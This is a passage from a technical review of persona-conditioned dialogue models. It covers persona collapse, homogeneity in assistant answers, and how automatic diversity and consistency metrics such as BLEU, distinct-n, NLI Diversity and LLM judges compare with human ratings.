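QuirkyMind leaves the language model's own weights unchanged. A small network turns a summary of the persona into 32 additional input vectors. In the first stage of training, a loss pulls the model's internal state towards the answer the survey respondent gave and away from the other options. The second stage trains the network to make the model express that answer in words. This repeats over several survey questions, a process the paper calls multi-turn refinement. Finally, low-rank adapters (small sets of added weights) fit the model to the task.

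The table compares a plain persona prompt with multi-turn refinement for personas whose opinions are typical of their group. Accuracy is measured on multiple-choice survey questions, while distinct-2 and BLEU-1 are measured on free-text replies.

| Model | Accuracy | Distinct-2 | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 28.6% → 35.4% | 98.7% → 91.7% | 0.06 → 0.05 |
| Qwen | 29.3% → 39.8% | 99.6% → 65.4% | 0.05 → 0.10 |
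| Mistral | 28.5% → 40.6% | 97.8% → 86.6% | 0.09 → 0.08 |

All three models became more accurate and less varied, and results for personas with atypical opinions were similar. According to the paper, the lost variety was "spurious", meaning it came from words unrelated to the persona. Its evidence is that the models maintained their BLEU scores while distinct-2 fell, and that typical and atypical personas had similar diversity scores after training.

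Overlap with the reference replies, measured by BLEU, stayed at 0.10 or below for all three models and fell for two of them. It should have risen if refinement had removed only irrelevant words. This doesn't prove that the lost words were relevant, because BLEU is a poor guide when so many replies are possible. The paper attributes spurious diversity especially to models refined with a single question, but the single-question version of Llama was slightly less varied than the fully refined one (89.4% versus 91.7%). Settling the matter would require people to judge whether the lost words suited the persona.

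Shorter replies may instead explain most of the measured loss of variety, at least for Qwen. A reply that never repeats a word can't repeat a pair of words, so distinct-2 should rarely be much lower than distinct-1. Yet on one of the seven survey topics, the refined Qwen model had a distinct-1 of 99.8% and a distinct-2 of 49.7%. This would happen if the software averaged the scores of separate replies and about half the replies were a single word, which contains no pairs and would score zero on distinct-2.

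One of Qwen's training runs probably failed as well. On the topic of journalism, its distinct-2 averaged 48.2% with a standard deviation of 68.2, which is exactly what one run at 96.4% and another at zero would give. Without the failed run, Qwen's overall average would be about 72% instead of 65%.

On PERSONA-CHAT, QuirkyMind's replies were more varied than those of a model with no persona.

| Method | Accuracy | Distinct-2 | Semantic diversity | Stereotype exaggeration |
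|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.103 | 0.382 | 0.654 | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.999 | 0.280 | 0.696 | 0.725 |
| PSP, an older method | 0.998 | 0.109 | 0.724 | 0.873 |
| QuirkyMind | 0.976 | 0.522 | 0.806 | 0.862 |

These results don't conflict with the survey results, because the baselines differ. In the survey test, the unrefined model already had the persona in its prompt. Here the baseline had no persona, so the facts in 400 different personas could add new words and topics.

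Ordinary fine-tuning reduced variety by one measure and increased it by another. Distinct-2 fell from 0.382 to 0.280, but semantic diversity, based on distances between embeddings, rose from 0.654 to 0.696. QuirkyMind raised both, and its accuracy fell by only about two points. The paper criticises PSP for turning personas into caricatures, but QuirkyMind's score for exaggerating stereotypes was almost as high as PSP's.

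### How persona collapse shows up in a population

A model can play each persona acceptably and still produce an unrealistic population. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, call this persona collapse. They gave eight models the same 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, occupation and personality traits. As each persona, the models answered a 44-statement personality questionnaire, judged 131 moral dilemmas and introduced themselves three times. The researchers compared the questionnaire answers with those of 2,058 people in the US.

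Each set of 44 answers is a point in a space with 44 dimensions. The researchers describe the resulting cloud of points with three measures:

- **Coverage** is how much of the human range the personas reach. Each person has a neighbourhood that extends to a fixed number of their nearest human neighbours, and coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one simulated persona.
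- **Uniformity** is how evenly the personas are spread. It uses a statistic that is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 when they form tight clusters.
- **Complexity** is the number of independent ways in which similar personas differ. If all personas lay on a single line from very anxious to very calm, it would be close to 1.

No model matched people on all three measures. Qwen3-4B had the highest coverage, at 0.80, but its complexity was 7.3, about half the human value of 14.4. MiniMax-M2-Her, a commercial role-play model, had a complexity of 22.3 and almost perfectly random scatter, but a coverage of only 0.06. Its personas varied so much that a diversity score with no human reference would have ranked the model first, but hardly any of them answered like a real person in the sample.

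Xiao and colleagues also checked whether personas expressed their assigned traits. They measured fidelity as the rank correlation between a trait's assigned level (low, neutral or high) and the persona's questionnaire score. The models with the highest fidelity exaggerated the differences between personas assigned different levels. In every model with a fidelity above 0.9, the high and low groups were more than six standard deviations apart. The gap in Qwen3-32B was 13.7 standard deviations, whereas personality researchers would normally call a gap of 2 "huge".

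That benchmark makes the exaggeration look somewhat worse than it is, because it comes from comparisons between groups such as men and women. Groups chosen for their level of a trait differ more on that trait. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the top third and bottom third are about 4.1 standard deviations apart by the same measure. The fidelity score also rises as the groups separate. With three equally common levels, it can't exceed about 0.94 unless many personas have identical scores, and it reaches that value only when the groups don't overlap at all. Even so, a gap of 13.7 is far larger than would be expected among people. A persona with high anxiety should sometimes give a calm answer, but with these models it rarely does.

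### Before and after persona training

Two of the models have versions trained further for role-play. CoSER-Llama-8B is Llama-3.1-8B with extra training on literary characters, and CoSER-Qwen-32B is Qwen3-32B with similar training. HER-32B is also based on Qwen3-32B, but its training added reinforcement learning. The table gives results on the personality questionnaire.

| | Coverage | Uniformity (0.5 = random scatter) | Complexity | Fidelity | Gap between high and low groups |
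|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |

Training on characters reduced coverage and complexity in both families. It also reduced fidelity, so these models lost some diversity and some consistency instead of trading one for the other. HER-32B had higher complexity than CoSER-Qwen-32B but covered less of the human range.

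CoSER-Llama-8B chose the middle option for 84% of the questionnaire statements, but this may reflect the questionnaire format more than the model's personas. Training on dialogue from fiction might have made it worse at filling in forms. On the moral dilemmas, it used the five options more evenly than any other model. With persona training, its complexity rose from 41.8 to 45.3 on the dilemmas and from 16.6 to 21.4 on self-introductions.

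More variety in these tasks doesn't necessarily mean that the personas are more distinct from one another. Each persona introduced itself three times, so differences between personas could be separated from chance variation. In the Llama pair, the share of variation in language due to personas fell from 33% to 28% with persona training. It fell from 34% to 23% with CoSER-Qwen-32B and was 22% with HER-32B. In terms of the entropy equation, variation within each persona increased relative to variation between personas. Neither task had a human reference, so it isn't clear how much variation would be realistic.

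The paired models are better evidence about the effect of training than unrelated models, because each pair shares the same original network. Training on fictional characters still changes the subject matter, style and length of replies all at once. CoSER-Qwen-32B's self-introductions averaged 1.3 paragraph breaks, compared with 6.0 for Qwen3-32B, and stated fewer of the assigned attributes. HER-32B wasn't trained from CoSER-Qwen-32B, which Xiao and colleagues built to approximate an intermediate stage of HER-32B's training. Reinforcement learning may therefore not be the only cause of the difference between those two models.

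The pairs can show that a particular package of training came with a narrower population on this questionnaire, but not which part of the package was responsible or whether training for consistency reduces diversity in general. All eight models had already had instruction training, so the study can't show how much of the collapse was present after the initial training on text. A cleaner experiment would train several copies of one model on the same conversations, change only the weight (such as α) on a consistency loss, and compare their replies with the same decoding settings.

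### Sameness in ordinary assistants

Models without persona training also give similar answers, so a persona-trained model's lack of variety may predate its persona training. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) introduced Infinity-Chat, a dataset of 26,000 open-ended questions from real chatbot users, and had models answer 100 of them 50 times each. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among one model's answers to a question was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

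Jiang and colleagues also gathered 31,250 human judgements of quality, from 25 people per item. People often disagreed about which answer was better, and different answers could have similar average ratings, so having only one good answer per question can't explain the sameness of the models' replies. Reward models, which score replies during training, agreed less with people when the answers were of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues suggest that such scores lead models to overvalue one of several equally good answers. This is plausible, but correlations usually fall when researchers select items with similar ratings, and the study doesn't test what caused the sameness.

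The amount of sameness is also disputed. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original comparison was with answers to different questions, which have a similarity of about 0.11. They instead compared answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as describing time as a river or as a thief in response to "Write a metaphor involving time". These pairs already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

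In the original study, 61% of same-question pairs exceeded 0.8 in similarity even with min-p sampling, two to three times the share in the stricter comparison, so some of the effect remains under the stricter comparison. When a language model labelled the time metaphors, 90% of the original answers included a river. But people have also long compared time to a river, and without human answers to the same questions, nobody can tell whether models are unusually repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowdworkers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

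They also found that prompts such as one asking for a poet's unexpected imagery increased embedding diversity, but they didn't measure the quality of the answers. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, measured both diversity and quality while keeping the model, Gemma-4-31B, fixed. They prompted it with sets of personas chosen to be far apart in an embedding space. In their most effective method, a language model repeatedly rewrote personas and the system kept those least like the rest. The table shows results for Infinity-Chat questions.

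| Prompt | Average similarity | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.946 | 95.0% |
| Random personas | 0.864 | 100% |
| Personas evolved to differ | 0.798 | 99.2% |

Because the model stayed the same, the difference must come from the prompts. Much of the sameness in its answers was therefore not set by its training. An answer counted as "valid" if another language model judged that it did what the question asked, so a reply could be valid even if it contradicted its persona.

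On a second task, listing unusual uses for everyday objects such as a tin can, evolved personas raised the diversity score from 1.42 to 2.53, while the average usefulness rating fell slightly, from 4.30 to 4.08. Combining the personas with a prompt to be creative raised diversity to 6.11, but usefulness fell to 3.38. Nearly all the suggestions were still valid, so measuring validity alone would not have revealed the drop in usefulness.

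## Studies that compare automatic scores with human judgement

Much of the evidence on consistency and diversity comes from automatic scores, so it matters whether they agree with human judgement. In dialogue, BLEU agrees only weakly with people's ratings of single replies. Distinct-n detects changes in wording much better than changes in meaning. Newer scores that measure variety of meaning agree better with people, but most tests of these scores are small, and one of the scores can rise when a chatbot contradicts its persona.

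### How researchers validate a score

To validate a score, researchers ask people to rate some replies and then calculate the correlation between the ratings and the score. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the ratings and scores follow a straight line, while Spearman's compares only their rank orders.

People can judge the quality of a single reply, but they need a set of replies to judge diversity, either several replies to one context or one reply to each of many contexts.

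The correlation also depends on how many replies go into each data point. Suppose two chatbots differ by 0.02 in average BLEU, while the scores of their single replies scatter by about 0.1 around those averages. Comparing one reply from each is almost no help in telling which chatbot has the higher average. Averages over 100 replies scatter by only 0.01, so the chatbot with the higher average will usually come out ahead. Correlations across systems therefore tend to be higher than correlations across replies, but they are calculated from far fewer data points. With eight systems, a Pearson correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

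### BLEU and the quality of replies

In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) had 25 computer science volunteers rate replies from 1 to 5 for how reasonable they were in context. Each volunteer rated 100 replies from Twitter conversations and 100 from Ubuntu technical-support chats. Each context had five replies: one by a person, three picked or written by different models, and one taken at random from elsewhere in the data. The random reply should have made the test easier for automatic scores, since any useful score ought to rank it low.

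BLEU-2 had a Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.36 on Twitter and 0.04 on Ubuntu. When the researchers split the raters into two random groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at about 0.95, so noisy ratings can't explain BLEU-2's low correlations. Removing punctuation and common function words lowered the Twitter correlation to 0.20, so part of the agreement there came from text that carries little meaning.

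BLEU was sensitive to length too. Twitter replies that were about six or more words longer or shorter than the reference had an average BLEU-1 of 0.10, compared with 0.17 for the rest. People rated the two groups almost equally, at 2.57 and 2.66.

Adding references brings automatic scores closer to human judgement. When Gupta and colleagues added references, human replies moved to the top of the BLEU ranking. They also collected ratings of 500 replies, and the table compares their BLEU-2 results with others.

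| Study | Each data point | References | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Lowe and colleagues, Twitter | One reply | One | 0.36 |
| Liu, Lowe and colleagues, Ubuntu | One reply | One | 0.04 |
| Gupta and colleagues | One reply | One | 0.03 |
| Gupta and colleagues | One reply | Five | 0.21 |
| Galley and colleagues | Difference between two systems over 100 replies | One | 0.26 |
| Galley and colleagues | Difference between two systems over 100 replies | Several, well rated | 0.34 |
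| Galley and colleagues | Difference between two systems over 100 replies | Several, good and bad | 0.32 |

The last three rows come from Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015), in *ΔBLEU*. They searched 29 million Twitter exchanges for replies to similar messages and used these as extra references. Some were unsuitable, so raters gave each reply a weight from −1 to 1. In their modified BLEU, each matching word sequence gets the weight of the highest-weighted reference that contains it.

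In one example, the message suggests playing in the rain. A reference reply about loving the sound of thunder has a weight of 0.9, and another, "ohh i love that song", has a weight of −0.2. If a system writes "i love", the phrase gets the higher weight because it occurs in both references, but "that song" lowers the score because it occurs only in the second. With all references included, weighted BLEU reached a correlation of 0.48 with human judgement, compared with 0.32 for ordinary BLEU. Including the bad references lowered the correlation for ordinary BLEU but raised it for weighted BLEU. Every new test set needs a round of human ratings, though researchers can reuse the ratings for later systems.

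Even a correlation of 0.48 leaves a lot of disagreement between automatic scores and human ratings, and it comes from averages over 100 replies. In all of these studies, raters judged whether a reply suited the conversation, not whether it contradicted a persona. A higher BLEU score is therefore weak evidence that replies are better, and weaker evidence that they are more consistent.

### Correcting distinct-n for length

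Liu, Sabour and colleagues, who showed that distinct-n falls as texts get longer, proposed dividing by the number of different words one would expect in a text of that length:

adjusted distinct = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]).

N is the number of different words in the replies, C is the total number of words, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the expected number of different words if all V words were equally likely. A program that draws words this way should score about 1, however long its replies are.

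People don't use all words equally often, so the correction can be incomplete. Suppose 10,000 words of replies contain 1,500 different words and 20,000 words contain 2,121, following the rough rule that the number of different words in English text grows with the square root of its length. Distinct-1 then falls 29%, from 0.150 to 0.106. With a vocabulary of 30,000, the adjusted score falls 18%, from 0.176 to 0.145. Liu, Sabour and colleagues report that their adjusted score holds steady for text like film subtitles and Reddit posts but declines for longer texts from Twitter.

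Crowdworkers rated replies from ten dialogue training methods, with 100 sets of 15 replies per method and at least three workers per set. On everyday conversations, the Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.42 for distinct-1 and 0.62 for the adjusted score. For example, two methods tied at 2.35 on distinct-1, but one wrote longer replies (9.9 words on average, compared with 8.7). That method had both a higher adjusted score and higher ratings from the crowdworkers.

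The improvement was much smaller on film subtitles, from 0.62 to 0.65. On everyday conversations, the Pearson correlation also rose only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.70. Both Pearson values depend heavily on one method that came first on both scores and in the ratings, and without it they drop to 0.34 and 0.40. The adjusted score seems to be a modest improvement, and there is little reason to prefer the original when reply lengths differ.

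### Variety of wording and variety of meaning

Tevet and Berant tested scores on sets of replies whose diversity they had controlled. In the first test, a model wrote ten replies to each Reddit comment at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, and a good score should rise with temperature. In the second, crowdworkers wrote five replies to a comment, making the content of the replies as different as possible. The same workers then picked one of their replies and rephrased it five times. The original replies vary in both content and wording, while the rephrased ones vary only in wording.

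Stasaski and Hearst (2022) added their own score to these tests in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*. An NLI classifier compares every pair of replies in both directions. Each contradiction adds 1 to the score, each entailment subtracts 1, and neutral pairs add nothing. The version in the table uses the classifier's confidence instead of 1. The Sentence-BERT score uses a model that turns sentences into vectors, and is based on how far apart the replies' vectors are.

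| Measure | Spearman correlation with temperature | Spearman correlation with variety of content |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Sentence-BERT distance | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| NLI Diversity, with confidence | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Human ratings | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The content test has only two levels, high and low, so even a perfect score could reach a correlation of only about 0.87. At best, Distinct-n could sort the sets into the right class 67% of the time, compared with 81% for human ratings and 50% for guessing. The difference between NLI Diversity and Sentence-BERT distance is well within the margin of error.

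An invented example shows how scores for wording and meaning can rank two sets of replies in opposite orders. Each of the six replies answers "What will you do later?" in five words.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | i will walk my dogs | nothing much is planned tonight |
| Second reply | i will call my mum | my evening looks completely free |
| Third reply | i will cook my dinner | i have no commitments later |
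| Distinct-1 | 9/15 = 0.60 | 15/15 = 1.00 |
| NLI Diversity, without confidence | 0 | −6 |

The NLI values are based on the assumption that the classifier labels every pair in Set 1 as neutral and every pair in Set 2 as entailment. Set 1 contains three different plans. Set 2 contains one answer in three wordings, yet it gets a perfect Distinct-1 score.

Human ratings of diversity also have problems. In pilot tests, Tevet and Berant found that people rate a varied set as less diverse if the replies are bad. They therefore asked workers to rate the quality of one reply first, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. Workers also struggled to rate sets of more than ten replies. When asked only about variety of form, they still gave higher ratings to sets with varied content, so people don't separate wording from meaning very well.

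### When contradictions count as diversity

NLI Diversity is a poor fit for persona dialogue because it gives higher scores to replies that contradict each other. Suppose a chatbot whose persona has two cats answers the same question about pets five times. Each reply is compared with the other four, which gives 20 comparisons.

| Five replies | Contradictions | Entailments | NLI Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
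| Three versions of "Yes, two cats", two of "I have no pets" | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Five different replies that all fit the persona | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five versions of "Yes, two cats" | 0 | 20 | −20 |

Stasaski and Hearst's diversity score rises when a chatbot's replies contradict each other. They designed it for open conversations, where a yes and a no may both be good replies. But when a persona settles the answer, for example by stating that the chatbot has cats, a chatbot that contradicts this in some replies gets the highest score. The score can then create an apparent trade-off between consistency and diversity, because fixing the contradictions lowers it.

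Counting only entailments would avoid this, and their data suggest that it would predict human ratings about as well. In the content test, the number of entailments alone had a correlation of −0.65 with human diversity ratings, as strong as the 0.64 for the full score. The correlation for the number of contradictions alone was only 0.46.

They also used the score to choose replies. Their method samples five replies, then repeatedly discards the one that contributes least to the score and samples a replacement. It stops when more than ten of the 20 comparisons are contradictions or it has drawn 20 new samples. With the chatbot DialoGPT on everyday conversations, the average score rose from 4.1 to 10.2 after about six new samples. BLEU against several human references barely changed, from 0.317 to 0.318, which they took as a sign that the replies were still relevant. This is weak evidence because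 BLEU tracks quality poorly, and it doesn't show whether the replies contradict earlier turns.

### Semantic entropy

NLI Diversity compares replies to a single context, so it can't detect that a chatbot gives the same five replies to every context. In *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation*, Han, Kim and Chang (2022) proposed a corpus-level score. They convert the human replies in a training set into vectors and group them into 20 clusters of similar meaning. They then assign the system's test-set replies to these clusters and calculate the entropy of the resulting distribution. With natural logarithms, a system that uses all 20 clusters equally scores 3.0, and one that uses only five equally scores 1.6.

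One study tested semantic entropy, an automatic diversity score, on eight systems made by combining two chatbots with four decoding methods. Raters compared the systems in pairs, using each system's replies to ten contexts. Semantic entropy had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with the diversity ratings, compared with 0.35 for distinct-3.

With only eight systems, these figures are very uncertain. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.25 to 0.96 for semantic entropy and from −0.47 to 0.85 for distinct-3. The entropy of three-word sequences, which ignores meaning, reached 0.70. Much of semantic entropy's advantage over distinct-3 may therefore come from using frequencies, which show how often a system repeats its most common phrases.

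Like distinct-n, semantic entropy ignores the context. Gupta and colleagues tested their own score, which takes suitability into account and measures how well a system's replies cover the human references. Raters first marked the suitable replies and then rated how much the replies differed in meaning. The score had a Spearman correlation of 0.21 with their ratings, compared with 0.02 for distinct-1 and −0.13 for distinct-2. This is still low, given that the score was designed to measure almost exactly what the raters judged.

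### Four scores and what a total hides

*Towards Holistic and Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Generation* (Pang, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2020) measures four properties separately. Coherence is the average log-probability that GPT-2 assigns to the words of a reply after the preceding message, and fluency is the same average computed without that message. Diversity is the entropy of word sequences in replies to five versions of one message. For self-consistency, an NLI classifier estimates how likely the reply is to contradict each of the speaker's earlier utterances.

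Raters agreed more about diversity when they saw replies to five paraphrases of one message than when they saw replies to five unrelated messages. Replies to unrelated messages nearly always looked varied, and one rater's scores had an average correlation of only 0.21 with those of the others. With paraphrases, the average correlation rose to 0.78. The Spearman correlation between single-word entropy and the ratings also rose, from 0.32 to about 0.7. For self-consistency, testing chatbots with paraphrased questions raised the correlation from 0.27 to about 0.65.

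On questions about the speaker, part of the trade-off between consistency and diversity scores comes from how the two tests score replies. In one conversation, a chatbot says it would rather cooperate than lead. When asked again whether it is a follower or a leader, it says it does not want to be a follower. Raters and the classifier both judged this inconsistent, but giving different answers to two versions of a question also raises the diversity score.

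Pang and colleagues didn't add up their scores, and an invented comparison shows why a total would mislead.

| | Coherence | Fluency | Diversity | Self-consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Chatbot 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Chatbot 1 is dull but reliable and Chatbot 2 is lively but contradicts itself, yet they have the same average score. Giving slightly more weight to either diversity or self-consistency would change which one ranks higher. An overall score can also reward dullness, because coherence measures based on probability favour common replies. In the example by Li, Galley and colleagues, "I don't know" was a more likely answer to "How old are you?" than "Twenty-five", so the dull reply would get the higher coherence score.

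Pang and colleagues had people rate 50 dialogues for coherence, fluency, consistency and diversity. Only coherence and fluency were clearly related, with a correlation of 0.42. The correlations between all other pairs were below 0.1. Pang and colleagues conclude that evaluators need to measure all four properties, which seems right. But ratings of a fixed set of dialogues can't show whether consistency and diversity can improve independently, because they don't show what happens to one when developers change a system to improve the other.

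### What people prefer in a conversation

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that changed one property of a persona chatbot at a time. More than 100 crowdworkers tested each of the 28 versions, exchanging six turns with it and then answering questions about aspects such as interest, fluency and whether it made sense.

Most of the controls added a bonus or penalty to each word during decoding. Penalising word pairs that the chatbot had already used made the largest difference. Ratings improved on every aspect and came close to those of human partners on everything except how human the chatbot seemed. With the best setting, the chatbot repeated word pairs less often than people do.

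More specific replies also made the chatbot more engaging, up to a point. The researchers measured specificity by how rare a reply's words were in the training data. People found the chatbot most engaging when its words were about as rare as those in human replies. They also found it more interesting and a better listener at that setting than with repetition control alone, but less fluent and less sensible. With a very strong bonus for rare words, the chatbot produced gibberish. With a strong penalty for them, it answered a law student with "Oh".

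Tying replies more closely to the other person's last message, by favouring words similar in meaning to those in it, didn't help at any of the three strengths tested. When asked about going out for coffee, the chatbot said "I do, usually at starbucks" with a moderate bonus for such words, and listed drinks with a strong one. Even at the moderate setting, the rating for making sense fell from 3.70 to 3.41 out of 4. The researchers had expected an improvement because, in their own check of 100 examples, this version seemed less likely to ignore the user. Similarity of words is a crude form of agreement with the context, so this result doesn't show that people are indifferent to consistency.

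The way researchers ask people to judge conversations also affects the results. The more specific versions showed no clear gain when people rated interest on a scale. But when new raters compared two conversations side by side, 75.5% found the version with the most engaging specificity setting more interesting than the version with repetition control alone. Raters chose a version with an even stronger bonus for rare words in 84.1% of its comparisons. The replies people find most interesting may therefore not make the most engaging conversation.

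### Repetition across many replies

A rater who sees one reply cannot tell whether the chatbot gives it to everyone. Even a rater who sees several may miss substantial repetition, such as a chatbot using the same stock reply 5% of the time, whatever the context.

| Replies seen by one rater | Chance of seeing the stock reply at least twice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 6, as in the chats by See and colleagues | 3% |
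| 10, as in the sets by Han and colleagues | 9% |
| 15, as in the sets by Liu, Sabour and colleagues | 17% |
| 100 | 96% |

If each rater sees only one reply, averaging over many raters cannot reveal repetition. Replies can therefore get high ratings even when they vary very little across users.

*Artificial Hivemind* found this kind of sameness in answers to open-ended questions, although its extent is disputed. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) does include a human comparison. It reports that answers to creativity tests varied much less across a group of language models than across a group of people, even after adjusting for differences in the structure of the answers. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike.

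*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found in a human study that people judge similarity by both content and form, such as how an answer is organised. Embeddings of whole replies captured content only partly and form hardly at all, so embedding similarity is a poor substitute for human judgement. Distinct-n has the opposite weakness, because it detects wording but misses content.

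The apparent trend also depends on the measure. Between 2024 and 2026, models became more repetitive across their own answers on most of the paper's 25 measures. Different models also appeared more alike over time when measured with embeddings, but their wording and detailed content became less similar.

### Language models as judges

Many recent studies replace human raters with a language model, and what this judge measures depends on the texts it is given. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) gives the judge one continuation from each of two systems and has it rate their "diversity" by looking for rich information and varied vocabulary, which measures variety within a text. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) gives the judge 32 solutions to the same maths problem and has it rate how much their reasoning, formulas and overall approach differ, which measures per-context diversity. Checking these ratings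 against people would be hard, because a set of 32 is more than three times the size at which human raters began to struggle.

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) compared an automatic judge with people on sets of four replies. Both scored from 0 to 1 how strongly they considered a new model's set more diverse than the baseline's. The paper calls the two sets of scores highly correlated, but the 18 pairs of scores it publishes have a Pearson correlation of only 0.41. The average score was 0.67 for the judge and 0.66 for people. The judge therefore seems able to tell which model is more diverse overall, but less able to tell which prompts produce a large difference.

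Agreement was higher in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026). On 100 samples, the judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, and people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. People agreed with each other less on the diversity questions, which covered genre, tone and style, than on quality. On the diversity questions, the judge agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other.

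This doesn't mean the judge is better than a person, as the paper partly acknowledges, because it compared the judge with the raters' combined verdict. Suppose three people and a judge each answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time, independently. Two of the people will agree 68% of the time, but the judge will agree with the majority of the three 74% of the time. The judge looks better only because a majority makes fewer mistakes than one person.

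There is less evidence on judges of consistency. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) ran a related test of whether 100 generated outputs were valid. A Qwen3.5 model matched the human labels 80.9% of the time, but GPT-5.4 matched Qwen's verdicts only 73.4% of the time. The two judges that Chu and colleagues used gave very different average scores for persona consistency. Results from different judges are therefore not interchangeable, even when the judges agree on the general trend.

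Language models used as judges also have known biases. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that these judges tend to favour longer answers and can change their verdict when the two answers swap places. They found weaker signs that judges prefer their own answers. A preference for length could matter here, because correcting a reply often makes it longer. The prompt in *Beyond Temperature* also risks biasing the judge, because it labels one continuation "LoRA Generated", after the training method under test, which hints at which system wrote it.

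Karouzos and colleagues used a judge to rate quality on eight tasks without checkable answers, including summaries and stories. They presented those ratings only as background to their diversity results, because judges have known limitations on creative and value-laden tasks.
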